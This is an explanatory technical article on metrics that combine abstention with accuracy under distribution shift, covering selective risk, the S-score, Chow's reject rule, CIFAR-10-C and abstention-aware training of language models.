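# Metrics that combine safe failure with accuracy under distribution shift

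## What safe failure means and how it is counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and usually test it on further examples from the same source. In use, it often receives pictures that differ from its training data, such as pictures taken in fog or with a different camera. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it tends to reduce accuracy. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He argues that no training set can cover every situation, because the world keeps changing after training ends. He proposes that a system should detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action.

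An ordinary neural network makes a prediction for any input, even when that prediction is very uncertain. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, therefore add a supervisor, which monitors the uncertainty of each prediction. When the uncertainty is too high, the system ignores the prediction and runs a fallback, such as stopping a self-driving car at the side of the street or passing a photograph to a person.

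A system abstains when it declines to give a prediction. A safe failure is an input that the model would have got wrong but on which the system abstains. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that the system accepts and passes on. Researchers have not settled on one standard metric called "safe failure", and they count these events in several ways.

### The safe state in dependability engineering

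The idea of safe failure comes from engineers who build computers for uses such as railways and aircraft, and who assume that every component will eventually fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, so a safe system may still have failures that do little harm. It calls a system fail-controlled if it fails only in the ways its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent. A fail-halt system fails by stopping, while a fail-safe system has only minor failures, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service.

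They also distinguish detected errors, which come with an error signal, from latent errors, which do not. A silent failure is a latent error. Silent failures matter because when one component delivers a wrong output, the larger system that relies on it contains a fault.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025). They aim to turn misclassifications into omissions, because the surrounding system can plan for a missing answer more easily than for a wrong one. Whether an omission is safe depends on the application. In railway systems, components exchange messages in regular cycles, and a component that stays silent for many cycles counts as faulty, so repeated abstentions can lead to a safe stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely. The counts below record only whether the classifier declined to answer, on the assumption that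 a working fallback is in place.

### Four outcomes and six measures

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe a classifier that can abstain as a pair of functions. One function, f, predicts a class. The other, g, returns 1 to accept the prediction or 0 to answer "don't know". In most systems, g accepts a prediction if its confidence score reaches a threshold. The reject option was already about 60 years old when they applied it to deep networks.

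Each input then has one of four outcomes, since the prediction is either correct or wrong and the system either accepts or declines it. Suppose that a system receives 100 inputs with these results:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| Declined | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The 6 wrong and accepted predictions are silent failures, and the 14 wrong and declined ones are safe failures. The 10 correct predictions that the system declined are false alarms. Six measures follow from the table:

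| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct, before any abstention | 80/100 | 80% |
| Coverage | Share of all inputs on which the system answers | 76/100 | 76% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among accepted predictions | 6/76 | 7.9% |
| Generalized risk | Share of all inputs that end as silent failures | 6/100 | 6% |
| Errors caught | Share of wrong predictions that the system declines | 14/20 | 70% |
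| False-alarm rate | Share of correct predictions that the system declines | 10/80 | 12.5% |

Selective risk and generalized risk have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), who formulated generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe selective risk as a conditional probability and generalized risk as a joint probability. Selective risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it. A patient whose scan has just been accepted would want to know this risk, which is 7.9% in the example. Generalized risk is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. A hospital would use this risk, 6% in the example, to estimate how many of all its incoming scans will end in an unnoticed error. Generalized risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

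Neither risk is informative without coverage. If a stricter threshold left 38 accepted predictions, 3 of them wrong, selective risk would stay at 7.9% and generalized risk would fall to 3%, but the system would give 35 correct answers instead of 70.

Khokhar and colleagues call the share of errors caught the "ε drop", the relative fall in misclassifications. They pair it with the share of declined predictions that were wrong, which is 14 out of 24 in the example, or 58%. The pairing guards against the trivial solution of declining everything. A system that does this catches 100% of its errors and has no silent failures, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, its coverage is zero, and its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero.

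Someone has to pick a threshold between that extreme and a system that always answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pose the problem. "Bounded improvement" means fixing the highest tolerable selective risk and then maximizing coverage, while "bounded abstention" means fixing the lowest tolerable coverage and then minimizing selective risk.

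Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed the risk in advance. Their algorithm sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search for a threshold. At each step it computes an upper bound on the true error rate from the errors in the accepted part of the sample. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network with 93.5% accuracy. With a target of 1% error, the network answered 78.6% of the held-out images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The bound holds with 99.9% probability if later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Distribution shift breaks that condition, so a threshold that was safe on clean images has no guarantee on corrupted ones.

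### Making fewer errors, or catching them

A developer can reduce silent failures by improving the classifier, so that it makes fewer errors, or by improving the confidence score, so that the system declines more of the inputs the classifier still gets wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers should judge the two together, and the 100-input example shows why.

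On accuracy alone, a rival classifier that answers every input and scores 85% looks better than the example system, which scores 80%. But the rival produces 15 silent failures, compared with the example system's 6.

Scoring detection alone can also mislead, because a worse classifier can score higher. Suppose a change in training makes the example classifier worse, so that the 10 correct predictions it used to decline are now wrong and nothing else changes. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The share of errors caught rises from 70% to 80%, because the system now declines 24 of 30 errors, and the false-alarm rate drops from 12.5% to zero. Both detection measures improve, but users receive the same 76 answers as before, including the same 6 errors.

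Jaeger and colleagues describe this problem for failure AUROC, a common detection score that equals the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Many methods for producing confidence scores also alter the classifier, for instance by using a different training loss. This changes which predictions are wrong, so each method is scored on a different set of errors. A method that lowers accuracy can get a higher failure AUROC if the errors it adds are easy to detect.

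They also object to a habit in research on out-of-distribution detection, where the task is to flag inputs that differ from the training data. Detectors get credit for flagging unfamiliar images even when the classifier gets them right. If a photograph is slightly too bright but the network still recognises the frog in it, flagging the image counts as detecting a shift, although for the user it is a false alarm.

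Several scores are meant to combine safe failure with accuracy. The 2021 S-score does so at a single threshold, while AURC and AUGRC average a risk over all thresholds.

### Where the confidence score comes from

Most classification networks end in a softmax layer, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class. These numbers add up to 1, and the largest is the simplest confidence score. If it is 0.91, a system with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the prediction, while one with a threshold of 0.99 declines it.

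Entropy is a common alternative. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the softmax outputs, and measures how widely those outputs spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally, so low entropy means high confidence. Entropy and the maximum softmax output can rank images differently. For example, one image might get 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", while another gets 0.6 for "ship" and the remaining 0.4 is spread evenly over nine other classes. The second image has the higher maximum but also the higher entropy (1.55 against 0.69), so the choice of score determines which image a system declines first.

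Other methods compare several predictions for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and a deep ensemble trains several networks from different starting points. Disagreement between the predictions indicates uncertainty, but both methods need more computation than a single prediction.

According to Weiss and Tonella, critics say softmax scores lack a sound theoretical basis and can severely overstate a network's confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv answer that abstention needs only a good ranking, with wrong predictions below correct ones, not accurate probabilities. In their test on ImageNet, a large image collection, the softmax maximum gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while Monte Carlo dropout gave more than 20%. Their argument is sound for choosing which inputs to decline within one set of images. But if an operator fixes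 a threshold in advance and applies it to shifted inputs, the level of the scores must also stay steady, which a good ranking does not ensure.

### The construction of CIFAR-10-C

To compare classifiers under distribution shift, researchers need a shift that they can reproduce. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made one by applying computer-generated damage to existing test images. Their main dataset, ImageNet-C, uses ImageNet pictures, and they released CIFAR-10-C as a smaller edition. It has 15 main corruption types in four groups:

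- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type has five severities, from barely visible to very destructive, which gives 75 conditions. The labels stay the same because adding fog to an image of a frog, for example, doesn't change which animal it shows.

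Researchers should not train on these corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how a network performs on types of damage absent from its training data. They supply four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Software does not always separate the two sets. The CIFAR loader in the Python library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar*) lists extra types alongside the main ones, so anyone comparing two averages over "CIFAR-10-C" should check which files each average includes.

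The benchmark's own summary scores are error rates. Mean corruption error divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. Relative mean corruption error does the same with the rise in errors over clean images. On ImageNet-C, the newer network ResNet-50 did much better than AlexNet on mean corruption error (76.7 against 100) but slightly worse on the relative version (105.0 against 100). It made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall. Both scores are calculated as if the network answers every time, so they don't account for abstention.

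*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the record that accompanies the download, states that each corruption file begins with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5, and that all the corruption files share one label file. The 75 conditions therefore contain 750,000 images made from only 10,000 photographs. A photograph that is hard to classify when clean is likely to be hard in many conditions, so results from different conditions are not independent samples. A model that keeps learning as it works through the conditions also processes the same photographs repeatedly, corrupted in different ways.

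### Two meanings of "continual"

Two groups of researchers use "continual" to describe models that keep learning, and both test on CIFAR-10-C. In supervised continual learning, a model trains on labeled data from a sequence of tasks or domains, for example two object classes first and two others later. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks destroys what the model learned from earlier ones. Corrupted images can be used as an extra test after a stage of training.

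Test-time adaptation updates a trained model, called the source model, on unlabelled test inputs as they arrive. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) describe a loop in which the method changes part of the model using only the current batch of images and the model's own predictions on it, then applies the changed model to the next batch. The lightest method they examine re-estimates the statistics that the network's normalization layers use to rescale signals. Another, TENT, also adjusts a small set of parameters in those layers to lower the entropy of the predictions.

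In this second field, "continual" means that the model keeps its changes from one corruption to the next, so its mistakes can accumulate. In another protocol, the experimenter restores the source model before each new corruption. Forgetting is a concern here too, and a method called CoTTA counters it by resetting a random selection of parameters to their source values at every step.

Accuracy figures from the two fields are hard to compare. The supervised learner has trained on correct answers, whereas the adapting model has learned only from its own predictions, which may be wrong, and experimenters score it while it is still changing. Abstention complicates the comparison further, because TENT lowers the entropy of predictions whether or not they are correct, and a system may use entropy as its confidence score. A threshold chosen for the source model may therefore accept errors from the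 adapted model that it would have rejected before adaptation.

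## Combining accuracy and acceptance in one score: the S-score of 2021

Weiss and Tonella proposed the S-score in the same 2021 paper as their supervisor, a component that accepts a network's prediction only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. The score combines two measures from the 100-input example, the accuracy on accepted inputs (one minus selective risk) and the acceptance rate (coverage).

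Earlier metrics assessed the network and the supervisor separately. Weiss and Tonella object that this ignores how the two interact. Once the supervisor triggers the fallback, the system no longer uses the network's prediction, so they see no point in scoring the network on that input. They want the network to be accurate on the inputs the supervisor accepts, and the supervisor to reject as few inputs as possible. The second aim is open to question, because a supervisor should reject many inputs if the network gets many of them wrong.

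### How the supervisor sets its threshold

Developers often tune a detector by maximizing a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Weiss and Tonella argue that this does not work for a supervisor, because the developer does not know in advance which inputs will cause errors in use. Any available examples may not resemble the conditions in which the system is later used.

They therefore set the threshold using only the false-alarm rate. If a network classifies 960 of 1,000 clean validation images correctly and the developer wants a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer sorts those 960 images by uncertainty and places the threshold so that about 10 fall above it. Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a tolerable error rate instead. The false-alarm rule needs no corrupted images. However, it doesn't show how many errors the supervisor will catch, and the chosen rate holds only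 if later inputs resemble the validation set.

### The formula and its weight

Write a for the accuracy on accepted inputs and D for the acceptance rate. The basic score, S1, is their harmonic mean:

S1 = 2aD / (a + D)

In the 100-input example, a is 70/76, or 0.92, and D is 0.76, so S1 is 0.83. S1 is modeled on the F1 score, which is also a harmonic mean. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two values, so a system cannot get a high score by declining almost everything. If it answers only 10% of inputs and gets all of them right, the ordinary average of a and D is 0.55, but S1 is 0.18.

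A weighted version lets the user favour one of the two parts:

S_b = (1 + b²)aD / (b²a + D)

Accuracy gets 1/(1 + b²) of the total weight, and acceptance gets the rest. The two weights are equal when b = 1. Accuracy gets 80% of the weight when b = 0.5 and 20% when b = 2, so a small b suits a cautious user. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022), the journal version of the study, describes b as a setting for risk-aversion.

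The score also works for networks that predict a quantity instead of a class, once the developer has rescaled their performance to between 0 and 1. The 2022 version corrects the rescaling term in the formula, which doesn't affect classifiers because their accuracy already lies in that range.

### The study

Weiss and Tonella tested supervisors on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, a collection of European traffic signs, and ImageNet. Each had a clean test set and a corrupted one. The corrupted digits came from MNIST-C, an existing benchmark, and the other corrupted images came from applying Hendrycks and Dietterich's transformations.

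They compared single networks, Monte Carlo dropout with up to 100 random runs, and ensembles of up to 50 networks. For ImageNet they used eight pretrained networks, so they could not build ensembles. They set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and their main table gives the results for 1% and 10%.

Every supervisor kept or raised the accuracy on accepted inputs, but none had the highest S1 on every dataset and at every threshold. On the three datasets with ensembles, the best average rank among 11 methods was 3.94, achieved by ensembles that measured uncertainty by variation ratio, the share of member networks that disagree with the overall prediction. The highest softmax output of a single network came second, at 5.14, ahead of every dropout method and the other ensemble methods. Weiss and Tonella recommend ensembles where enough computing power is available, and single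 networks as a compromise that needs less.

The four datasets did not test distribution shift equally well. With a single network, corruption cut accuracy from 96% to 74% on MNIST and from 74% to 50% on ImageNet, but only from 81% to 79% on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82% on both the clean and the corrupted images, and S1 was also unchanged, at 0.90 for the 1% setting and 0.85 for the 10% setting. In the 2022 rerun, one type of network did slightly better on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images than on the clean ones. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show little about how a supervisor performs when corruption causes many new errors.

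### Three operating points on corrupted digits

The corrupted MNIST results are more informative because the network made many more errors there. The table below uses the highest softmax output of a single network as the confidence score. Weiss and Tonella report a, D and S1 for the two supervised settings, and the other values follow from the formulas.

| | No supervisor | 1% setting | 10% setting |
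|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on accepted inputs (a) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Acceptance rate (D) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers, aD | 74.0% | 68.9% | 46.1% |
| Silent failures, D(1 − a) | 26.0% | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| S1 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| S_b with b = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| S_b with b = 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The percentages are shares of all inputs. At the 10% setting, the system declined about 38% of its correct predictions, so the false-alarm rate chosen on clean digits did not hold on corrupted ones.

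S1 is higher at the 1% setting than at the 10% setting, although the 1% setting lets through about seven times as many silent failures. It is highest with no supervisor, when 26% of inputs become silent failures. The 2022 rerun showed almost the same pattern. Its network was 76% accurate on the corrupted digits, which gives an S1 of 0.86 without a supervisor, compared with 0.83 and 0.65 at the two supervised settings.

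This ranking is reasonable for some applications. Moving from the 1% to the 10% setting avoids silent failures on 11.2% of inputs but gives up correct answers on 22.8%, or about two correct answers for every error avoided. That sacrifice might not be worthwhile in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it probably would be in a system that reads drug doses. S1 ranks the two settings the same way in both cases.

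Changing the weight can reverse the ranking. With b = 0.5, the 1% setting scores highest and answering everything scores lowest. Among these three operating points, answering everything ranks first when accuracy has less than about 58% of the weight, the 1% setting ranks first between 58% and 85%, and the 10% setting ranks first above 85%. A published S-score therefore means little unless the reader knows b and has a reason to accept it.

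### Why a good supervisor can score no better than none

On the corrupted digits, a perfect supervisor for the same network would accept the 74% of predictions that are correct and decline the 26% that are wrong, so a = 1, D = 0.74 and S1 = 0.85. Without a supervisor, a = 0.74 and D = 1, and S1 is again 0.85. S1 is a harmonic mean with equal weights, so swapping its two inputs does not change it. It therefore gives the same score to a system with no silent failures and a system in which every error is silent.

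The reason is that D falls by the same amount whenever the system declines an input, whether the prediction was right (a false alarm) or wrong (a safe failure). A safe failure also raises a. The highest S1 that any supervisor could reach with this network is 0.86, which would require declining only about 14 of the 26 percentage points of wrong predictions and accepting the rest. The weighted score does separate the two extremes. With b = 0.5, the perfect supervisor scores 0.93 and the system without one scores 0.78.

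A related problem is that accepting more wrong predictions can raise the score when the acceptance rate is low. In the 10% setting, the system accepts 48% of inputs. If it accepted a further 20% of inputs and got all of them wrong, silent failures would rise from 1.9% to 21.9% of inputs. S1 would also rise, from 0.64 to 0.68, because the gain in acceptance would outweigh the loss of accuracy. With equal weights, accepting a few more wrong predictions raises the score whenever the acceptance rate D is smaller than the accuracy a. For other weights, the condition is that D is smaller than b²a, so with b = 0.5 it can hold only if the system accepts less than a quarter of its inputs.

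Weiss and Tonella fixed the false-alarm rate first and then compared methods at that rate, so they did not use S1 to choose a threshold. If two methods accept the same share of inputs, the more accurate one scores higher for every value of b. A method that is better on both a and D also scores higher for every b. On clean CIFAR-10 at the 10% setting, for example, an ensemble that averages its softmax outputs had a = 0.94 and D = 0.83, while the single network had a = 0.90 and D = 0.80.

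But equal false-alarm rates on clean validation images do not guarantee equal acceptance on corrupted ones. Two ensemble methods on corrupted MNIST show how far apart they can be at the 10% setting:

| Uncertainty measure | a | D | S1 | Silent failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Variation ratio | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 5.9% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.8% |

Mutual information also measures disagreement among the member networks. Its S1 is much lower, but the system that uses it lets through about one-seventh as many errors.

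Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. Variation ratio can take only as many values as there are networks in the ensemble. Weiss and Tonella point out that a developer therefore cannot match a target false-alarm rate exactly. On clean digits at the 10% setting, variation ratio accepted 95% of images, while the other ensemble methods accepted 87% or 88%. Its threshold was in effect looser, and the extra acceptance counts in its favor under S1. This probably contributed to its first place in the average ranking, and so to the 2021 paper's advice to use variation ratio when enough computing power is available.

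The choice of score also affects how large the benefit of abstention appears. Weiss and Tonella say that on corrupted MNIST the system without a supervisor makes six times as many faulty predictions as the supervised one at the 10% setting. The factor of six comes from comparing selective risks of 26% and 4%. Generalized risk falls from 26% to 1.9%, a factor of more than 13, but more than half of the inputs need a fallback.

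### Later uses

The score's inventors have not always used it in their later work. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, 2022) compared how well 16 supervisors separate ordinary inputs from highly uncertain ones, using AUROC, which measures only detection.

*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) also uses the S-score. It presents a system designed to reduce the cost of sending every input to a large model on a remote server. A small network on the user's device makes the first prediction. If a supervisor measures too much uncertainty in that prediction, the system sends the input to the large model. A second supervisor checks the large model's prediction and triggers the fallback if that prediction is also too uncertain.

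They compared this design with the small network and its supervisor alone, and reported the score for b = 0.5, 1 and 2. On a test of film reviews at the 1% setting, both systems accepted 98% of inputs, but the two-model system got 91% of them right and the small network got 80%. The two-model system therefore scored higher at all three values of b.

The weights disagreed on SQuADv2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passage does not answer. The large model was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For 63% of the questions, neither model gave a correct answer. These are the results at the 10% setting, with the two-model system sending 72% of questions to GPT-3:

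| | Small model alone | Two models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on accepted inputs (a) | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Acceptance rate (D) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Silent failures | 40% | 55% |
| S_b with b = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| S1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| S_b with b = 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The small model scores higher with b = 0.5, and the two-model system does with b = 2. They tie on S1, even though the two-model system lets through wrong answers on an additional 15% of all questions. Weiss and Tonella suggest that the cause is how they set the thresholds. They adjusted only the second supervisor to reach the target false-alarm rate, so wrong answers that the first supervisor had accepted stayed in the results.

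Researchers disagree about how to count a justified refusal on this test. According to Weiss and Tonella, much other work on SQuADv2 counts declining an unanswerable question as a correct answer. They reject this as unrealistic because a refusal does not give the user an answer. Under their convention, however, declining such a question lowers the acceptance rate, even though no system could have answered it correctly from the passage.

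The 2023 experiments used only data similar to the training data, so they add no evidence about distribution shift. Weiss and Tonella leave users to choose b according to their attitude to risk. It is hard to choose b from practical knowledge because it does not correspond to a fixed penalty per error. A hospital may be able to estimate how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a second reading by a doctor, and a score that assigns a fixed value to each outcome can use that estimate directly.

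## Putting a price on abstention

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital 20 times as much as having a doctor read the scan when the model abstains, and a correct answer costs nothing. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, an abstention should score 0.95, because it loses one-twentieth as much as an error. In general, if abstaining costs R and an error costs E, an abstention should score c = 1 − R/E.

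### The rule for answering

Let p be the probability that a prediction is correct. If the system answers, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If it abstains, it scores c. It should therefore answer when p is greater than c and abstain when p is smaller. Researchers call this Chow's reject rule, after C. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. With c = 0.95, the hospital should accept only predictions that have more than a 95% chance of being right. The hospital can use c as the threshold for the confidence score, provided that the score is a true probability.

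Exams with negative marking use the same score in another form. Subtracting c from each of the three values and dividing by 1 − c gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −c/(1 − c) for an error. This rescaling never changes which of two systems has the higher average score. The penalty for an error is 1 when c = 0.5, 3 when c = 0.75 and 9 when c = 0.9. At the hospital's value of c = 0.95, one error cancels out 19 correct answers.

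### The corrupted digits at different prices

The S-score's ranking of three settings on corrupted MNIST depended on its weight b, so it did not show which was best. If each abstention instead has a fixed value c, a setting's score is its share of correct answers plus c times its share of abstentions. The table shows these scores for Weiss and Tonella's results, with the 1% setting as the loose threshold and the 10% setting as the strict one.

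| | Score | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No supervisor | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Loose threshold | 0.689 + 0.18c | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Strict threshold | 0.461 + 0.52c | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Answering everything is best when c is below about 0.28, the loose threshold is best from there to about 0.67, and the strict threshold is best above that. These cutoffs are approximate because the published figures have only two decimals.

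Chow's rule explains where they fall. The loose threshold declines 18% of inputs, and the network would have been right on about 28% of those. Declining them is better than answering if an abstention is worth more than 0.28. The strict threshold declines a further 34% of inputs, on which the network would have been right about 67% of the time. A user who prefers the strict threshold therefore judges that, compared with abstaining, an error loses at least twice as much as a correct answer gains. Above c = 0.96, even the predictions that the strict threshold accepts are not reliable enough, and declining everything would be better.

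The priced score also avoids two faults of S1. With a perfect supervisor, this network would score 0.74 + 0.26c, which is higher than its score with no supervisor whenever c is above zero. S1 gives the same score in both cases. Accepting more wrong predictions also always lowers the priced score, because each one earns 0 instead of c.

### The price at which a safety wrapper pays

Khokhar and colleagues describe fail-controlled classifiers, in which a wrapper of checks around the classifier can reject its predictions. They call each rejection an omission and each silent failure a residual misclassification. They do not assign a value to omissions, but their results show how large c must be to justify the checks. A wrapper raises the score if c is greater than the share of its rejected predictions that were correct.

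They tested this on three tabular datasets, where a classifier had to distinguish normal operation from attacks or faults. To imitate unfamiliar conditions, they removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data but kept them in the test data, where these made up 8% to 20% of cases. One of their designs, the safety wrapper, rejects a prediction if a second classifier finds the input suspicious or if the main classifier's highest class probability is below 0.8. These are the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The last column is calculated from their figures.

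| Task | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | Pays if c is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks on a network | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 0.56 |
| Faults in a metro system | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.01 |
| Errors in software services | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 0.48 |

On the metro data, almost all the predictions the wrapper rejected were errors, so it is worth using at nearly any value of c. On the network data it removed four-fifths of the errors, but more than half of the predictions it rejected were correct. Results were worse on altered photographs of flowers, where wrappers would be worth using only when c is above about 0.6 for one neural network and 0.7 for another.

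The 0.8 threshold also shows how much Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. With accurate probabilities, it would be the right threshold for c = 0.8. But a single decision tree always gave a probability of 1, so the threshold rejected nothing and left its errors on the network data at 12.3%. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical classifier, the same threshold rejected 62.1% of inputs and cut errors from 24.5% to 1.7%. Khokhar and colleagues chose 0.8 after seeing their experimental results, because it gave a reasonable number of rejections. They advise developers to calibrate the threshold for each classifier.

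### Scores that reward guessing

Plain accuracy is this score with c = 0, so an abstention earns nothing and a guess can never do worse. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. If an abstention earned 0.5, the same guess would score 0.25 less on average than abstaining.

How a metric scores abstention matters for large language models, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the vast majority of evaluations of these models use right-or-wrong grading, which favors guessing over abstaining. It also reports that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to sound certain.

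Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that test instructions should state a confidence target t and the penalty for a wrong answer. Most earlier tests with penalties left them out of the instructions, so a model could not adjust to them. With an explicit target, one model can do best at every target by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. They list penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but the formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3 for a target of 0.75. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above about 67%.

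They also want these targets in established tests, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, not only special tests for false statements. This is sensible, because a developer competing on the established tests would otherwise still gain from a model that guesses.

### Training with a price

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward abstention during training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and each update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A success earns 1, a fallback earns c and an error earns 0. The fallback could be writing "I don't know", restoring a database to an earlier state or passing the task to another model.

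Standard training methods handled this reward badly. In one experiment, a small network moved through a maze and could either look for the goal or walk to an easy-to-reach safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. When trained with a standard algorithm called RLOO, the network stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1. At c = 0.3 or above, it soon went to the safe square every time, even though every maze had a solution.

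At the start, the network could reach the goal in only about 20% of attempts, so falling back was correct under Chow's rule at a price of 0.3. But the rule treats p as fixed, and training is supposed to raise it. Once the network almost always falls back, it has few successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that under the plain reward, the average update shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes nearly certain.

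Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) log(P_success) + c log(1 − P_error)

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability approaches zero, so the updates stay large when success is rare. In practice, the algorithm makes several attempts at each task and gives each success more weight when successes are fewer. For example, if 32 attempts include 2 successes and 10 fallbacks, and c = 0.4, each success gets 7.5 times the weight of a fallback under the settings used for language models, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward.

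The new formula also changes which behavior is best. If a model attempts a task with probability q and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula is highest at q = (1 − c)/(1 − p), or at q = 1 if that expression is greater than 1. The model should always attempt a task when p is above c, as under Chow's rule, but it should also sometimes attempt tasks when p is below c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.6, it would make an attempt half the time and get an average priced score of 0.7, compared with 0.8 if it always fell back. GracefulRL therefore trades some of the priced score for training that is less likely to collapse. Collapse still occurred in the maze with c = 0.8, where the network ended up always falling back when it had 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it had 64.

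The mathematics experiments used two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on DAPO-Math-17K, a dataset of about 17,000 problems. Each model learned five prices at once, from 0 to 0.8. A sentence at the end of each problem indicated the price, with instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "be careful and avoid guessing". The main baseline was RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer. The experiments applied a series of thresholds to that confidence.

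The paper compares the methods on four sets of problems: MATH500, AIME questions, AMC questions, and the numerical questions in JEEBench. It plots the success rate against the error rate for each price or threshold and calls the resulting curve a reliability frontier. Over the four sets combined, GracefulRL had more successes at the same error rate for both model sizes.

The effect was largest on AIME, where raising c from 0 to 0.8 cut the 4B model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of answers and lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of the additional fallbacks replaced successes, so the cautious setting scores higher at any price above roughly 0.04. However, AIME is a favorable test for abstention because the model got most of the problems wrong.

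The comparison with RLCR is weaker evidence for the 1.7B model. On the training data, that model output only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, which left few useful thresholds to try. Arora and colleagues also used MATH500, one of the four test sets, to choose which version of each model to keep.

### What a shift does to the rule

Suppose a classifier assigns 0.9 confidence to each image in a group and c = 0.8. If it is right 90% of the time, answering scores an average of 0.9 per image and Chow's rule gives the best decision. Now suppose fog reduces its accuracy to 60% but its confidence stays at 0.9. The classifier still answers every image because 0.9 is above 0.8, but it averages 0.6 per image when it could score 0.8 by abstaining. With negative marking, where the penalty is 4, it averages −1 per image, while abstaining would score 0.

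An evaluator with the correct labels can see this loss in the score, but a deployed system has no labels. The system can also make the opposite mistake. If its confidence drops to 0.7 while its accuracy stays at 0.9, it declines every image and loses 0.1 on each.

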